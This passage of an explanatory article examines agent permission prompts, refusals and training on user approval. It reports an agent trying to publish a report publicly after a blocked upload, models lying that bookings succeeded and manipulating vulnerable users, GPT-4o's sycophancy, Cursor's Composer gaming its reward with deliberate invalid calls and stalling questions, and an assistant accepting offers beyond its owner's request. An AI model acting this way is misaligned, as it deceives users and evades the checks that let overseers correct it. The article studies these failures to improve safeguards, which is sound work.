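The instruction relies on the agent's judgment, but the reviewer can also check what the agent tries instead. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. Anthropic says that after a block, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks for approval, but it gives no figure for how often Claude's new approach respects the reason for the block.

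After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes. This lets the user correct the reviewer, whose blocks are only guesses about what the user authorised. But the count doesn't distinguish three attempts at the same result from three unrelated mistakes.

In runs with no user to ask, Claude Code originally stopped after that many blocks. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it instead refuses the action and lets Claude keep working. This saves useful work when the reviewer is wrong, but nobody explains the boundary to Claude.

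### Whether reasons improve later behaviour

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that a refusal message state who or what refused the action and that the action did not happen. It warns that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds, but does not settle whether models retry a refused action in a different form.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to tell an agent why its action was rejected. They gave five Qwen models 278 customer service tasks each, with simulated customers, and blocked any action that broke a formal version of the company's policy. In one condition, the agent learned only that the action hadn't run. In the other, it also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

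| | Bare denial | Denial with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked requests | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The third row counts an action only if the agent first met the missing requirement, so it measures how often the agent fulfilled the rule's purpose. The improvement on this measure was statistically significant, but the difference in completed tasks was not. Agents with no checks completed 72.7% of tasks, significantly more than those that received bare denials.

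These results suggest that giving a reason for a rejection helps, but the reasons were unusually good. Each came from an exact rule, and the hint often told the agent what to do next, whereas a hurried user might write only "not like this".

Explaining what was wrong with an action can also fail to stop a model from repeating it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that six small models became more likely to repeat a failed action after seeing it and its error message. In 19% of cases, the model's most likely next output was an exact copy of the failed action, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the action in the conversation. The study tested errors rather than refusals, but a refusal also leaves the rejected request in the conversation.

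Larger models don't always respond well either. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), when a search tool refused questions that had no answer in its sources, three models declined to answer 83.7% of these questions, up from 24.4%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3.2%, up from 1.4%.

Agents can also apply a reason too widely. *Seq@K* (2026) reports that models given specific written feedback sometimes changed parts of their work that the feedback didn't cover. Some revisions fixed the stated problem but broke something that had been right.

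For training, it helps to know what the user wanted instead. Borovkov and colleagues took cases where staff had rejected a suggestion and done something else, and trained a model to prefer the replacement to the suggestion. Its accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.0% with one method and 68.7% with another. The researchers think this is partly because many of the rejected suggestions were acceptable. When they added the replacements to the training data as ordinary examples, accuracy on a set of previously rejected cases rose from 14.9% to 25.7%, and accuracy on routine cases barely fell. They recommend that staff choose from standard reasons when they reject a suggestion.

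Permission prompts could also ask a follow-up question after each refusal. If users refuse three prompts in every hundred, this would add only three questions. The user could choose "not this way", "not now" or "not at all", or skip the question.

Until the user answers, the agent could treat the refusal as ruling out the result as well as the action. If the user refused to let it open the password file, it would leave the database alone and run the tests that don't need a login. If the user objected only to opening that file, this would cause a short delay. For small edits that are easy to undo, it would usually be safe enough to assume that the refusal covers only the action. None of these experiments tested asking the user such a question, so we don't know whether people would answer it more carefully than they answer the prompt.

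## What happens when the system is trained on approvals it can influence?

A system that learns from approvals and rejections also affects which ones it gets. It decides when to ask for approval, and the agent often writes the description the user reads. Either can create a feedback loop, in which the system's mistakes distort the data it learns from next.

### When an agent stops asking

Once an action becomes automatic, the user no longer sees a prompt for it and so can't refuse it. An agent that wrongly infers permission therefore stops getting the answers that could correct it, while an agent that asks too often keeps getting them.

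Suppose an agent stops asking about a type of action after five approvals in a row. The user doesn't want the action but approves each request with a probability of 86.4%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. If each decision is independent, the user approves all of the first five requests 48% of the time, and the agent stops asking after about eight prompts on average. With a more careful user, who approves 40% of unwanted requests, the agent would stop asking after about 160 prompts on average.

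Hedwig has a similar weakness. Unless the developer reads the end-of-session summary of its automatic actions and objects, nothing lowers their scores.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) showed how an agent can stop asking too early. The agents fetched and put away objects for 40 simulated users, or chose products for 20 others, and stored what they learned about each user as short notes. Some agents could ask a question before acting, some received a correction after a mistake, and some had both kinds of feedback. Partway through, the researchers changed the users' preferences, for example from Coke to Sprite. They then tested the agents on new tasks without feedback.

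| Agent | Household tasks, before and after the change | Shopping tasks, before and after the change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3%, then 44.8% | 27.8%, then 27.0% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1%, then 35.7% | 34.4%, then 56.0% |
| Corrections afterwards | 67.9%, then 68.3% | 38.9%, then 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5%, then 68.8% | 41.3%, then 70.3% |

After the change, the agent that could only ask beforehand rarely asked, because its notes looked certain. In the household tasks, it did worse than an agent with no memory. But it improved in the shopping tasks, so outdated notes aren't always worse than none.

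The researchers also prove why both kinds of feedback help. If preferences change K times over T tasks, an agent that never receives corrections can make a number of mistakes proportional to T. An agent with both kinds of feedback makes a number of mistakes that grows no faster than

K + γT / m^k

where γ is the share of tasks in which the agent is unsure, and k is the number of questions it asks about each of those, with m possible answers to each question. The first term allows about one mistake per change of preference. The proof assumes that the user corrects the agent at the first mistake. That is a reasonable price when the mistake is the wrong drink, but a single push to a public repository may already be too many.

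Software can also ask again about a random sample of the actions it has made automatic. If it asked about one action in 20, a user who approves 86.4% of unwanted requests would let an average of about 147 unwanted actions come up before refusing one. For a user who approves 40%, the figure is about 33. Random questions would therefore find false grants slowly, but they would produce some evidence about actions that otherwise produce none. Asking whenever something important changes, such as the destination of a push, would be more useful.

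### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Corrections help only if the user's reaction reflects how well the agent did. A model trained to get good reactions can learn to produce them without doing better work.

OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

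The update did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later called wrong, and began to withdraw it on April 28.

Users' approval was therefore part of both the training and the test. If users tend to reward flattery, a test based on their reactions will also favour a flattering model. But the update combined several changes, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

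OpenAI admitted in a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when user tests look good. OpenAI later reported significant progress in reducing sycophancy with GPT-5.

### Models trained on simulated users

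A few months before the GPT-4o update, researchers had produced much worse behaviour in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. They had it talk to simulated users, collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for especially good or bad conversations, trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process. The conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts and covered therapy, travel bookings, politics and advice about risky choices.

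The booking conversations are the closest to permission prompts, because the user had to judge something they couldn't see. The model tried to book a ticket, but the tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted this. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

In the therapy conversations, the researchers also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise those users from details in the conversation and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour could easily go unnoticed in an average over all users.

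Safeguards had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from learning to lie about success, but it instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

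The experiments used small models and simulated users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. Outside the 2% experiment and its variations, every user gave feedback that the model could exploit. The results show what this kind of training can produce, but they don't measure how often that happens in real products.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern when they trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, even though the researchers had explicitly told the models to be truthful.

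A permission system could develop the same problem if its reward counted approvals. An agent might learn to describe a code push as "saving your finished work" because people approve that more often than "sending this code to a public server". This is an inference, since none of these experiments trained an agent on permission prompts. But Hossain and colleagues did find that volunteers approved more of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description than when they saw the exact details.

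### Later tests of sycophancy

Researchers disagree about how much human feedback contributes to sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that flaws in people's feedback can lead a model to put agreement ahead of accuracy, and notes that sycophancy often increases during training meant to make models behave better.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak preference for agreement in three datasets of human choices between AI responses. In one, the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in the second dataset and 1.5 in the third. It was often largest where agreeing was appropriate, such as when the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, people in one dataset favoured agreement by 23.4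 points, while people in another slightly favoured disagreement.

The researchers then tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, so stored information about a user can make a model more agreeable without further training. Wu and colleagues' permission predictor also takes a description of the user as input. The study of sycophancy didn't cover permission decisions, but the result is a good reason to test whether such a profile makes a predictor approve actions too readily.

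Replacing human ratings with a model's doesn't necessarily help. In a smaller experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained one model against scoring instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, and another against instructions that played those values down. The first model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found a model that scores responses for training sometimes preferred responses that could weaken users' ability to judge and act for themselves, even though its own training had aimed for helpful, honest and harmless answers.

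### How Cursor's models learned to avoid bad feedback

In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a simplified version of the reward for Cursor's Tab model is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

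so it pays to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities to make suggestions stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. Nearly all the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which helps when they interrupt someone's typing.

The same reward would be dangerous if applied to permission prompts. An agent that acts without triggering a prompt would also score 0, which is higher than its score for a refusal. Training could then favour actions that need no approval over requests the user might refuse.

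Cursor has seen its agent model, Composer, exploit gaps in its reward. Jackson and colleagues report that the company originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Asking is often appropriate, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking and do the work. Cursor changed the reward after its monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits.

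Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than an artificial test, and that each attempt to exploit the reward works like a bug report. That is a fair point about failures that users or staff notice, but someone who approves an action because of a misleading description has no reason to complain, at least until the damage appears.

### What real users' feedback adds

Companies have good reasons to keep learning from users despite these problems. In Cursor's tests of Composer 1.5, training on real use increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These gains are modest. Daily Dose of Data Science, a site that teaches machine learning, gives the same two measures as examples of what Cursor rewards, so the tests may partly have measured what the model was trained to improve, as with GPT-4o.

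*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) provides stronger evidence that users catch problems that models miss. The researchers collected 1,000 real cases in which a user had objected to a response or asked for clarification, then asked models to improve the response with and without the user's comment. A larger model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. A smaller model resolved it in 53% with the comment and 26% without it.

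A judge model decided whether each problem had been resolved. Its decisions agreed only weakly with a human's on these real conversations, but agreed much better in a second test, where the researchers planted the errors themselves. One planted error removed a condition from a database command, so that it would delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. With feedback on the errors, the larger model fixed 95.6% of them, up from 86.3%, and the smaller one fixed 77.9%, up from 42.7%.

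The judge also did badly when comparing the two revisions directly. In the real cases where only the revision based on the user's comment solved the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A company that relied only on model judges could therefore discard improvements users had asked for.

But these users explained what was wrong, and a click on "approve" or "reject" gives much less information. Just over half of the comments also weren't useful for other people who might ask the same question. Many permissions probably don't carry over to other users either, since one developer may be happy to publish code that another must keep private.

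A company can also learn from real use without rewarding every sign of approval. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an analysis of 1 million conversations, in about 6% of which people asked for personal guidance. Anthropic examined where Claude validated or praised people too much, and used the results in training newer models.

### Feedback after the consequences are known

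People may give better feedback once they know the outcome of what they are rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), tested this with chatbots that give shopping advice. Before a simulated customer rates the advice, another model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needed. The chatbot gains less from exaggerating because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what it claimed.

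The researchers then compared two trained chatbots in a study with 200 people. Participants had to find a product that met a given requirement, such as an 8K screen, and could get product details only from the chatbot. They rated the chatbot immediately after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
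|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the user, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so nobody could have told from them that one chatbot was misleading people. This is good evidence for delaying feedback, although the shopping task was simple and its outcome was clear. The researchers acknowledge that consequences are harder to simulate when they depend on many later events.

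For permission prompts, software could wait a week, then show the developer where each automatic push went and ask whether it should have happened. But a good outcome doesn't prove that the agent had permission. If an unauthorised push happens to do no harm, the developer may rate it highly, and training on that rating would encourage the agent to take the same risk again.

### When an update loosens an assistant's limits

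Feedback can also change an assistant through its saved instructions. For example, if users seem annoyed by questions, a developer might tell the assistant to show more initiative. Pei, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of update for Kicker, a personal health assistant, in *Safe Personal RSI*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, though here only the assistant's saved instructions changed, not the model's weights.

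The researchers wrote two deliberately risky edits. The milder one encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers and report finished work briefly. The stronger one told it to empty the inbox, share mailbox details on request and stop asking questions. They gave the assistant emails from outsiders who wanted private information or a commitment. In one case, a buyer offered 70% of an item's asking price. The owner had asked only for routine handling of the inbox, but with the stronger edit the assistant drafted replies accepting the offer.

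| Model | Violations in 140 runs, original instructions | With the initiative edit | With the stronger edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21 | 39 | 55 |

The edits barely affected the strongest model but nearly doubled, or more than doubled, the weakest model's violations.

Pei and colleagues propose checking each update before adoption:

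1. Run the old and new instructions on the same test cases, and repeat any failures.
2. Undo parts of the edit temporarily to find out which part causes the failure.
3. Try up to two repairs.
4. Adopt the result only if no type of violation occurs in more than 10% of runs, the highest rate is no worse than before, and the assistant is still at least about as useful. Otherwise, keep the old instructions.

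The check rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt the edits, 12 because of the risk and eight because the assistant became less useful. But none of the 20 repairs that used standard clauses passed. In a separate test, a language model rewrote the stronger edit for GPT-5.6 Luna and reduced violations from 9 in 84 runs to none. A broad handwritten rule about the owner's authority did equally well. Under stronger attacks, a repair developed on one Qwen model reduced violations on another from 58 to 15 in 84 runs.

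The check also compares only the most common type of violation, so another type could become more frequent without blocking the update. It gives no statistical guarantee either. Even if the 84 runs were independent, finding no violations would be compatible with a true violation rate of about 3.5%. When the check rejects an edit, the old instructions stay, even if they already fail as often as Qwen3-14B's did.

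Two of the problems did not come from the instructions. The researchers deleted an entry from the assistant's memory, but it was back when they checked 11 minutes later, probably because the software had extracted it again from the original records. In another test, the assistant had read-only access to an account, but its software didn't check a request to write a draft before passing it to the simulated email service, which refused it. Pei and colleagues conclude that tool permissions and stored information need their own checks, whatever the assistant's instructions are.

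### Keeping permission out of the reward

A more basic remedy is to train an agent on the quality of its work, while separate software decides what it may do. A user's approval would then allow the action but earn the agent no reward. The agent would have less reason to describe its actions in reassuring terms, and it wouldn't gain permissions because users liked a result.

The evidence for this is indirect, and separation wouldn't fully remove the incentive. Users rate finished work more highly, so an agent that gets past a permission check may still get a higher rating than one that stops. A company could remove sessions with unauthorised actions from the training data, but when Williams and colleagues used a similar filter, the model in the booking task learned a subtler way to get good ratings. Keeping some audits out of training would be safer, because the company could then check whether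 overreach has fallen or only become harder to detect.

In the push example, the agent could still use feedback to learn that the developer likes small commits and clear messages. But the software that runs `git push` would check the destination each time and ask the developer before pushing to a public repository, no matter how highly the developer had rated the agent's earlier work.
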